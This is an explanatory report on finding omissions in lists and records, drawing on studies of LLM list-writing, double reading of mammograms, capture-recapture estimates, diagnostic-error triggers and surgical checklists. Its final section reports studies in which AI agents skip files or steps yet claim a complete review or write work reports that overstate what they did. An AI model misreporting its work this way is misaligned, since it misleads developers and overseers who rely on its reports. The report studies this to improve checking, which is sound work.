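A fact list shifts the job of thinking of missing items from the reviewer to whoever writes the list. If the model that reads the transcript overlooks the clindamycin allergy, nobody will check the note for it, and the note can pass without it because every listed fact is present.

One way to find gaps in the list is to test it on cases where the right answer is known. Another is to have someone write a second list without seeing the first. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both.

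### Judging items and listing them

Chen and colleagues measured how much worse models are at writing a complete list than at judging single items. They gave each model 15 English words and a rule, such as that a word must have at least eight letters. In one task the model listed every word that fitted the rule, and in the other it answered yes or no for one word at a time.

They scored both tasks by F1, which is high only when a model picks most of the correct words and few wrong ones.

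| Model | F1 when judging single words | F1 when listing all that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.657 | 0.405 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.761 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 |

All 15 words were in the prompt, so the models did not have to think of candidates. The format caused part of the difficulty. When the 14B model had to mark every word as in or out in a single answer, its F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its score for judging words separately.

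The gap between listing and judging disappeared when the models wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it to the words. The three smaller models then scored at least 0.978. Reasoning before answering had a similar effect on stronger models. It raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98, level with its judging score, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96, slightly below its judging score.

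Both remedies need a short rule for deciding what belongs on the list, and "every fact that a good note should contain" doesn't come close to being one. "Every medicine named in the transcript" comes close, because a program could search the transcript for each name in a drug dictionary.

An incomplete list can also make another model less accurate if developers use it for training. Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model for naming a number that satisfied a rule. When they used an answer key written by the 14B model, which contained 93% of the correct numbers, the trained model was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% after training with a complete key. The gap was 18.5 points on a synonym task where the key contained only half of the accepted answers, though that figure is less reliable because the dictionary used for scoring was also incomplete.

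### Testing a list on a known answer

Programmers check code with a test suite, a set of inputs with the output expected for each. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for 164 short programming problems, then ran the suites on programs already known to be right or wrong. The suites from the four Qwen models accepted 19% to 42% of the correct programs. When the same models read a program and judged whether it was correct, they had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90.

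The suites did reject about 94–98% of the wrong programs, so a developer who tried them only on faulty code would have thought them excellent. Most failures came from wrong expected outputs. For example, if a suite for a word-counting program expects "the cat sat" to contain four words, every correct program fails and is missing from the set the suite accepts.

Reasoning helped less reliably here than on the word lists. On 80 of the problems, it raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, but GPT-5.1's fell from 0.56 to 0.48, though that drop may be due to chance.

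A simple check catches most of the bad test suites. Chen and colleagues ran each suite on one program known to be correct (a "probe") and discarded the suite if it rejected the program. This reduced the share of correct programs that the Qwen suites wrongly rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but only 20–39% of those suites were kept. Only 5% of the suites from Mistral 7B, a weaker model, were kept, and a quarter of those accepted every program, correct or not.

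Most of the discarded suites could be repaired, because the model had chosen useful inputs but worked out the expected outputs badly. The researchers ran the known-correct program on each test input and replaced any wrong expected output with the program's output. The share of the 14B model's suites that passed the probe rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs.

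These error rates make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Qwen models also wrote the programs used to measure them. The repaired suites wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs from other model families, compared with 3.6% of those from Qwen models. The method also requires a correct program, which a developer writing tests may not have yet.

The same idea works for fact lists. Checking a list against a complete note shows whether the list contains items that a good note can do without, but not what the list lacks. If the list has no entry for the allergy, the complete note will still pass. To find the gap, the reviewer needs a note known to lack the allergy, or a source whose important facts are already known. Fox and colleagues did the latter, using consultations they had written themselves. Their software's lists for these consultations lacked almost nothing, but real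 consultations may be harder.

### Two readers for each mammogram

When nobody knows the right answer, a second independent reading can reveal what the first one missed. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe routinely have two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. If they disagree, many programmes send the case to arbitration, where one or more further readers decide.

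*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what the second reader adds in 99,013 screening examinations. The second readers could not see the first reader's decision. The first readers called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers called back another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. This increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but a smaller share of the women added by the second readers had cancer (13%, compared with 21% for the first readers).

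Many second readers can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using records of 1.1 million women in England. These are their estimates for women attending their first screen:

| First reader's decision | Second reader calls the woman back, blinded | Second reader calls the woman back, not blinded |
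|---|---|---|
| Call back | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Do not call back | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers tended to follow a colleague who had found something suspicious. They did not seem to follow one who had found nothing, which would be worse for catching omissions. But the call-back rate in the second row is weak evidence of this, because most of those women had no cancer. The rate would hardly change even if unblinded readers missed more of the few cancers.

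Overall cancer detection was similar, at 0.88% with blinding and 0.86% without. The centres also differed in other ways, since first readers called back fewer women where the second reader was blinded, which the blinding cannot have caused. But in a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, of a programme without arbitration, blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers and unblinded reading 76%. Blinding therefore probably helps, but how much depends on what happens when the readers disagree.

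Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied how second readers handle a first reader's mistakes. Four radiologists saw mammograms with marks from either an AI system or another radiologist, and could remove marks or add their own. The second reader found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings (38%) where the first reader had missed it, and corrected the mistake in 193 of the 394 readings (49%) where the first reader had marked something in a healthy breast.

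The second readers corrected false marks somewhat more often than missed cancers, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The missed cancers may also have been unusually hard to see. All the second readers saw the marks, so the study cannot show how many of the 52 they would have found without them.

### AI as the second reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system from Google on past mammograms from two London screening centres. They kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader with the AI, and had pairs of readers arbitrate as they would in practice. After exclusions, the study covered 45,602 women.

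The researchers followed the women for 39 months, so they could also count cancers that both original readers might have missed. In 371 women, cancer came to light only later, either through symptoms or at the next screening. The percentages that Warren and colleagues report correspond to these numbers:

| Of 371 cancers that came to light later | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
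| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Called back after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI had flagged more than twice as many of these cancers as the human pair. Most of that advantage disappeared when people reviewed the flags. Reading with the AI detected 49.2% of all cancers and reading without it detected 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

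The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical, because the AI also flagged many healthy women. Arbitration raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared in the AI arrangement from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the arbitrators also dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. Experts had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of these, and in 36 the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and correctly saw healthy tissue could still miss the cancer elsewhere. AI judges of chatbot answers had a similar problem, often correctly calling an answer incomplete but naming the wrong omission.

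An independent reading helps only if the next reviewer can recognise what it found. This may be easier with a clinical note, because a reviewer can check a quotation from the transcript in seconds, while a faint shadow on a mammogram may remain ambiguous however long someone looks at it.

Replacing the second reader with AI reduced the number of human readings by 46%, after allowing for cases the AI could not handle, but increased arbitrations by 53%. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger test of the same arrangement, with 700,000 women at 30 sites. The trial was about to begin recruiting in November 2026, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

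Hospitals can also keep both human readers and add the AI. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used this design in Germany. A conference of readers reviewed any mammogram that either human reader or the software had flagged.

### Checking reports that radiologists later corrected

An AI system can also read an image afresh after the report is finished, and a reviewer can then compare its reading with the report. This is the closest medical parallel to checking an AI system's output against a new reading of its source. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022) tried it on chest X-rays from seven American hospitals in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*.

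The researchers started with 3,469 reports to which a radiologist had later added an addendum, a note that corrects or completes the original. They removed reports whose addenda dealt with typing errors, communication failures and similar matters. That left 279 in which the original had missed a finding or, far less often, put it on the wrong side of the body. The researchers then ran commercial software on the images.

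The software detected 98% of areas of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or collapsed), 96% of nodules, 87% of rib fractures and 84% of pneumothoraces (air that has leaked around the lung). Kaviani and colleagues report an overall rate of 96%, although the rates for the separate findings suggest a figure nearer 91%. Some of the researchers worked for the company.

The software found most of the errors in this set, but the set left out many others. The software read each image afresh but checked only for its own fixed list of findings, so the researchers had excluded 302 addenda about things it could not assess, such as hernias, broken collarbones and the position of tubes. With those included, it could have caught the errors in at most 279 of 581 addenda, or 48%.

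The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because Kaviani and colleagues did not run the software on films whose reports had needed no correction. They acknowledge that such software could lead to over-reporting. The software correctly cleared only 17% of the films without a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A hospital that audited every report would need to know how many false alarms its radiologists would have to check.

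Some recovered omissions also matter more than others. Of the 34 patients who had a CT scan because of a missed nodule, two had cancer and 31 had nodules that stayed the same on later scans.

### Estimating what both readers missed

Two independent readings can also show roughly how much both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks and releases them, and later catches a second sample. If most of the second sample already have marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

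If the first reader finds n₁ items, the second finds n₂, and m items are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m.

Suppose one reader lists 30 facts from a consultation and another lists 25, with 20 in common. The second reader found 20 of the first reader's 30 facts, or two thirds. If the second reader also found two thirds of all the facts, then 25 is two thirds of the total, so the total is 37.5. Together the readers found 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 facts, so about 2.5 are still missing.

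El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples. It adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives (31 × 26 ÷ 21) − 1, or 37.4. The 95% interval runs from about 33 to 41. The readers have already found 35 facts, so between zero and about six more could remain.

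That interval assumes that each reader has the same chance of finding every fact, whether or not the other reader found it. In practice, some facts are easier to notice than others. Suppose a consultation contains 50 facts, 30 easy to notice and 20 hard, and two equally skilled readers work separately.

| | Facts | Listed by each reader | Listed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (each reader lists 90%) | 30 | 27 | 24.3 |
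| Hard (each reader lists 20%) | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 50 | 31 | 25.1 |

The formula gives an estimated total of 31 × 31 ÷ 25.1, or 38.3 facts. The readers have found 36.9 between them, which would leave between one and two missing, but about 13 are actually missing. The large overlap among the easy facts makes both readers look more thorough than they are.

More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of all facts that each reader lists, and p₁₂ the share that both list. The estimate is then the true total multiplied by (p₁ × p₂) ÷ p₁₂. If the readers' finds are unrelated, p₁₂ equals p₁ × p₂ and the estimate is right. If they tend to find and miss the same facts, p₁₂ is larger and the estimate is too low. If one reader concentrates on medicines and the other on symptoms, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

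Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of capture-recapture on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions.

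Even a rough estimate may be good enough to decide whether to inspect a document again. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations with two inspectors, Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. That practice is easy to beat, since inspections found only 57% of defects on average in a review they cite.

The estimate is most useful as a warning. If the estimate from two similar readers' lists is that ten facts are missing, someone should look again. An estimate of zero may only mean that both readers tend to miss the same facts.

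### Two copies of one model

Two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. If both produce the same 30 facts, the formula estimates a total of 30 × 30 ÷ 30 = 30, which suggests that nothing is missing, however many facts they both missed.

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs may produce different lists. But at best, the formula estimates how many facts this model would list over many runs, which excludes any fact it never lists. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies a similar estimator to repeated runs and treats the result as a lower bound.

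Chen and colleagues found that combining repeated runs still leaves out many correct items. A single list from a Qwen model contained 28% to 42% of the correct items, depending on the model's size, and ten lists combined contained 43% to 55%. If a model's lists together never include more than 55 of 100 correct items, comparing more lists won't reveal the other 45.

Using models from different companies should help, but they also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. A stronger second model may therefore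 be less independent of the first.

These studies measured wrong answers, so they do not show how often two models omit the same fact from a list. A model can answer wrongly because another option looks plausible, but there is no such option when it overlooks a remark in a transcript. It would still be unwise to assume that two models' omissions are unrelated.

How a reviewer combines the lists also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

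A reviewer looking for omissions should keep every fact that appears on any list, then check each against the source. A majority vote would discard any fact that only one model had listed. The check cannot rely on the model's own filtering alone. When Chen and colleagues had each model filter its own ten combined lists, the results were no better overall than a single list. With a transcript, the reviewer can require a supporting quotation for each fact, so that a fact listed by only one model is kept if the patient mentioned it.

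## Steps never taken in medical care, and how records reveal them

Clinicians omit actions as well as facts. A patient's stool sample may test positive for blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer, without anyone arranging a colonoscopy to look for the cause. Checking the notes against the consultations would not reveal this, because each note may be a complete account of a visit where nobody mentioned the test. A reviewer has to work out what should have happened next and then look for it in the record.

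### Settling on a diagnosis too early

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), by Graber, Franklin and Gordon, analysed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers found no fault in seven cases and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, nearly six per case. Errors of thinking contributed to 74% of cases and organisational problems to 65%.

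The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was uncommon, and these doctors, like the mechanics with the incomplete fault tree, mostly knew enough to think of the right answer. A diagnosis that nobody considered doesn't appear in the record, but it often leads to a gap that a reviewer can look for, such as a test that nobody ordered.

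*Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) examined 190 diagnostic errors at two American health systems for steps that were never taken. Two other studies allow a rough comparison. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, by Gandhi and colleagues, used malpractice claims, and *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* used 2,057 randomly chosen consultations in English general practice.

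| Source of cases | Errors | Problems with ordering tests | Problems with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claims | 181 | 55% (failed to order an appropriate test) | 45% (no proper follow-up plan) |
| American primary care | 190 | 57.4% | 14.7% |
| English general practice | 89 | not reported separately | 48% |

One error can involve several problems, so these shares cannot be added together to get a total for steps not taken. Singh and colleagues also found that in 10% of cases the clinician had not contacted an appropriate specialist.

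The low follow-up figure in American primary care may reflect how Singh and colleagues found their cases. Most came from visits after which the patient unexpectedly returned or went into hospital within 14 days, but an ignored test result often takes much longer to cause trouble. The English reviewers read a random sample, so their findings did not depend on patients returning quickly.

Singh and colleagues found no list of possible diagnoses in the notes for 81.1% of their cases. This is consistent with premature closure, but without the same figure for visits that went well, it cannot show that writing such a list prevents errors.

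All these counts are probably inflated by hindsight. A reviewer who knows that a patient had pneumonia may think the cough needed an X-ray, although many patients with the same cough recover without one. Singh and colleagues told their reviewers to consider only information that the clinician had or could easily have obtained at the first visit, and a second reviewer confirmed each error, but they still list hindsight as a limitation. The reviewers of the malpractice claims even knew how the litigation had ended. In *Using case vignettes*, a study of acute care, knowing the outcome affected doctors' judgements of past cases.

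### Results that patients never heard about

Hindsight matters less when the record already contained a warning. If a laboratory reported a clearly abnormal result, a reviewer can ask whether anyone told the patient, regardless of what happened afterwards.

Casalino and colleagues studied how often 23 American primary care practices failed to tell patients about clinically significant abnormal test results, using a sample of more than 5,400 patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Frequency of failure to inform patients of clinically significant outpatient test results* (2009) gives a rate of 7.1% for failures to inform the patient or to document having done so. Science News' *Doctors don’t always relay important test results* reports that one in 14 of these results never reached the patient, which is slightly too strong, because some patients may have had a phone call that nobody wrote down.

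The sample may bias the rate in the other direction. Only 19 of the 98 community practices the researchers approached agreed to take part. If well-organised practices were more willing to let outsiders inspect their records, the rate elsewhere was higher.

### A rule that finds missing follow-up

Reading every record to find steps that were never taken would take far too long. Hospitals can use an electronic trigger, a database rule that picks out records for a person to review. Hospitals had mainly used triggers to find errors of commission, such as harmful drug reactions, according to *Electronic health record-based triggers to detect potential delays in cancer diagnosis* (Murphy, Laxmisan and colleagues, 2013). Murphy and colleagues wrote triggers to find four warning signs of prostate or bowel cancer that nobody had followed up.

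Their rule for a positive stool blood test works roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Find the warning sign | Selects patients with a positive stool blood test |
| Remove patients who need no action | Drops those outside the age range of about 40 to 75, and those with a colonoscopy in the past five years, known bowel cancer, a terminal illness or another listed reason |
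| Remove patients already followed up | Drops those who had a colonoscopy within 60 days |
| List the rest | Passes the remaining records to a reviewer |

Suppose a 62-year-old has a positive test on 1 March and no reason for exclusion. If the database shows a colonoscopy on 20 April, the software drops the patient. If it shows none by 30 April, the software adds the patient to the list. The reviewer does not have to think of colonoscopy unprompted, because the clinicians who wrote the rule already linked it to a positive test. They also set a deadline, because without one the software could not distinguish a missed colonoscopy from one that had not happened yet.

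The team applied a similar rule to the records of 292,587 patients, looking for raised levels of the protein PSA, which can indicate prostate cancer. The software found 1,082 patients with the warning sign. It removed 168 who needed no action and 488 who had received follow-up, which left 426. Reviewers read all 426 records and confirmed that 299 patients lacked the expected follow-up. For the other three warning signs, they read only a sample of the records.

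| Warning sign | Flagged records read | Real delays |
|---|---|---|
| Raised PSA | 426 | 70.2% |
| Positive stool blood test | 78 | 66.7% |
| Iron-deficiency anaemia | 120 | 67.5% |
| Visible rectal bleeding | 60 | 58.3% |

Roughly two flags in three were real delays, well above the 35% that Murphy and colleagues had set as the minimum for practical use. The software searched only coded fields, and most false PSA flags arose because the follow-up, or the reason for not doing one, appeared only in free-text notes. For example, a doctor might have treated a prostate infection but recorded it under a vague code such as "urinary tract infection".

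The delays a rule finds also depend on what it counts as follow-up. In 65.4% of the confirmed delays after a stool blood test, a clinician had ordered the follow-up but it had not happened within 60 days. The stool-test rule caught these cases because it required a completed colonoscopy. The PSA rule counted a request for a urology referral as follow-up, so it would have missed a patient whose appointment never took place.

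These percentages describe only the flagged patients. Calculating a detection rate would also require reading records that the software had not flagged. Singh and colleagues read such records for their triggers, which looked for unexpected returns instead of missing follow-up. They found errors in 20.9% of visits followed by an unplanned hospital stay, 5.4% of those followed by another kind of return, and 2.1% of those followed by neither.

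The 2.1% error rate among unflagged visits is low, but most visits were unflagged. Applying that rate to all 212,165 visits in the study gives about 4,500 errors, whereas reviewers found 177 in flagged visits. The estimate is rough because it is based on 13 errors in 614 visits. Still, a trigger can produce a useful list of visits to review and miss most errors.

### Telling the doctor

A list of delays helps patients only if someone acts on it. Murphy's group tested this in a cluster-randomised trial published in 2015, which Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016) describe in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*. The researchers divided 72 primary care clinicians equally between two arms, with all of each clinician's patients in the same arm.

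The researchers used triggers for lung, bowel and prostate cancer to search the records of about 118,400 patients, and flagged 1,256. Reviewers confirmed that 749 of them needed follow-up, and 733 remained in the trial after some clinicians left. In one arm, the researchers told the clinicians about the delays, while care in the other arm continued as usual.

| | Clinicians told | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
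| Bowel: median time to evaluation | 104 days | 200 days |
| Prostate: time until 40% of patients had an evaluation | 144 days | 192 days |
| Lung: median time to evaluation | 65 days | 93 days |
| All patients evaluated by the final review | 73.4% | 52.2% |

The differences were statistically significant except the one for the lung warning sign, which only 19 patients had. By the final review, seven months after the warning sign, telling clinicians had raised the share of patients evaluated by 21 percentage points. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 13 patients in the first arm and 10 in the second, far too few to show whether earlier evaluation improved patients' health.

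Meyer and colleagues first sent a secure e-mail. If nothing happened within a week, they called up to three times, and if they reached nobody, they told the clinic's director. They report that e-mails led to follow-up in 11.1% of cases and calls in 68.6%.

This comparison is biased against the e-mails. The patients credited to e-mails, calls and directors add up to 271, the same 73.4% who had been evaluated by the final review, so the study seems to have credited the calls with months of follow-up and the e-mails with only one week. Some of that follow-up would have happened without a call, since just over half of the patients in usual care were also evaluated. Even so, 98 patients in the first arm had not been evaluated by the final review, although a reviewer had confirmed the delay and the researchers had tried to tell someone about it.

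### Language models as a second filter

Language models can read free-text notes, which the database rules could not. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) used six models to review 288 emergency department cases that triggers had flagged. The patients had either gone home and returned for admission within 72 hours or moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

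Two physicians reviewed each case and settled any disagreement, with another physician's help if necessary. They found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 39 cases (13.5%). A review took about five minutes, so physicians spent about 45 minutes on the returning patients for each missed opportunity they found. Three of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Returns: missed opportunities detected | Returns: false alarms | Intensive care: missed opportunities detected | Intensive care: false alarms |
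|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7% | 44.1% | 55.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 33.5% | 33.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.9% | 17.1% | 5.6% | 2.5% |

Much of the variation came from different reporting thresholds. For the returning patients, all six models had ROC areas between 0.65 and 0.73, so they separated the cases about equally well. For the intensive care patients, GPT-5 had an area of 0.82, clearly the highest of the six, but it flagged only a third of the missed opportunities in its yes-or-no answers.

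The models also gave a probability for each case, which let the researchers choose a threshold afterwards. With the best model for each group and a threshold that kept at least 80% of the missed opportunities, physicians could have skipped 142 of the 288 cases and saved nearly 12 hours. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose both the models and the thresholds using the same 39 missed opportunities.

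A model's agreement with physicians was a poor guide to how many missed opportunities it detected. GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with individual physicians, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but detected only 10 of the 39 missed opportunities. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.31 and detected 28. Most cases contained no missed opportunity, so a model that rarely flags one will usually agree with a physician.

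The models had to answer a broad question, whether someone had missed an opportunity, and even the physicians agreed on only 81.9% of cases. A narrower question might suit a language model better. For instance, after a trigger flags a raised PSA result, a model could check the notes for a treated infection or a patient's refusal of further tests. That would address the main cause of false flags in the 2013 study, but Marks and colleagues did not test this approach.

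A model could also help at the start of the process, because some warning signs appear only in free text. In *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025) used language models to search PET-CT reports for unexpected findings that call for action.

### Surgical checklists

A trigger finds a missing step after the deadline has passed, while a surgical safety checklist is meant to prevent the omission by having the team confirm each step during the operation. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items in three parts, for use before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

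The first major study, by Haynes and colleagues (2009), compared results before and after hospitals introduced this list. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* compares the large improvements in that study with later results from Ontario, where a policy encouraging every hospital to adopt a checklist created a natural experiment. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

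| | Haynes: before | Haynes: after | Ontario: before | Ontario: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 11% | 7% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | no significant change |

*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?* summarises results from Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014). If the hospitals underdelivered, teams did not really carry out the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, favoured this explanation in an editorial. His doubts about the hospitals' own reports gave The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* its title.

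Evidence from elsewhere makes those doubts reasonable. Hospitals in Colorado had reported that using the checklist was standard practice. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained staff at ten hospitals watched 854 procedures and recorded whether the team completed each part. Teams often did not complete every part, and compliance differed between surgical specialties. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, say that infrequent or careless use probably limits the checklist's benefit.

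But poor compliance alone would have to be extreme to explain the Ontario result. In the first study, complications fell by a relative 36%. With 100,000 operations in each period, a relative fall of more than about 5% would probably have shown up in Ontario. If the list prevented 36% of complications whenever a team used it properly, Ontario's teams must have used it properly in fewer than about one operation in seven. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences between hospitals.

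The checklist itself probably also had a smaller effect in Ontario. Complications were already much rarer there, so teams may already have been carrying out many of the steps. Three months may also have been too short for them to change how they worked. Patient Safety Solutions describes a further debate over whether the checklist or a change in workplace culture caused the first study's improvement. The hospitals in that study improved even though their teams did not complete every item, which suggests that the items were not the only cause. In an article published by Longwoods, critics who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions.

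Other studies have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them. At one American centre, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections after six other kinds of surgery did not change significantly, and neither did deaths.

### Checking that a step happened

Despite these results, a list of steps is easier to verify than a list of places to look. If the list requires an antibiotic before the incision, the drug record should show a dose and a time. If it requires a count of sponges, the number at the end should match the number the team used. An observer in the room can see whether the surgeon and the anaesthetist stopped to confirm the patient's name.

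A checklist for reading images may instead include the item "ribs". Eye tracking could show that the radiologist looked at them, but radiologists look at most of the abnormalities they miss. The record would be the same whether the radiologist looked carefully and found no fracture or looked carelessly and missed one. Unlike giving a dose of antibiotic, which completes its checklist item, looking at the ribs doesn't settle whether there was something to find.

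The instruction to "consider other diagnoses" has the same weakness, so premature closure is hard to audit. A clinic could require the doctor to write down two alternatives and the test that would rule out each. A reviewer could then check whether the tests were done, but not whether the doctor took the alternatives seriously.

A tick is only a claim that the step happened, so the person checking needs evidence other than the tick itself. The Colorado observers got this evidence by watching, and the bowel cancer trigger did so by searching for a completed colonoscopy.

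## Checking an AI agent's work for actions it never took

The software running an AI agent usually logs the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and the messages it sends. A clinician can phone a patient without recording the call, but the software records most of an agent's actions automatically, so a missing entry is better evidence that the action never happened. Many users, though, read only the agent's final report, which may not mention the steps it skipped.

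Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, write a test for it and run all of the project's tests. The agent fixes the bug, writes the test and reports both, but never runs the full set. Every sentence in the report is true, and the code may work. The developer can discover the omission only by comparing the log with the original request.

### Files the agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that required reading a whole set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for every model to read at once. The models did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. The researchers asked the models to report what their review had covered.

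The researchers counted a file as opened if the log contained even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Each set of files contained one to four planted defects.

| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Missed a file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
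| Missed a file and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Missed a file and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

In the 213 silent runs, the report contained no false claim of full coverage for a reviewer to check against the log.

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, but only 1.8% of the time when they had not. The last column allows only a rough comparison, because the jobs differed in difficulty. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. That difference probably helps explain why the most candid runs also missed the most.

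Every model left at least one file unopened in more than half of its runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, opening every file in 47 of 100 runs. The researchers made the jobs demanding after finding that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the problem, so these rates do not describe ordinary work.

Dividing the work among several agents improved coverage of the files more than disclosure of gaps. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to hand parts of the job to subagents, which are other agents it directs. Using subagents increased the share of runs that covered every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it.

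### Right result, missing steps

Agents also skip steps when they follow a procedure. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks with written rules and recorded 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of these, the agent had not taken a required action or one that a rule about order depended on. The share of mistakes that were omissions may not be 76%, because this count includes some actions that the agent took with the wrong details, and one missing action may cause several failed checks.

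A test that checks only the result can miss actions an agent never took. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents acting on behalf of patients in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but only 52.5% passed the full check, which also covers permissions, evidence and prohibited actions. The gap therefore includes things the agent did wrong as well as things it left out. When given a verified route to follow, two models passed the full check more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the agents' main difficulty was working out which steps they needed.

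*CXBench* (2026), a test for customer-service agents, scores the outcome and the process separately and labels a correct outcome with a failed process a "false-pass". *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent gave the same correct answer to a question about some code, although in one of them it had not looked anything up. An agent that answers without looking anything up may get the next question wrong.

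### What final reports leave out

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for developers during real projects. The researchers found that 37.2% of the reports contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The largest group, about a third, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, the user wanted dropdown lists for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but separate controls on the same page still had text boxes. These cases include only problems that a user noticed, so they may underrepresent omissions that are hard to see.

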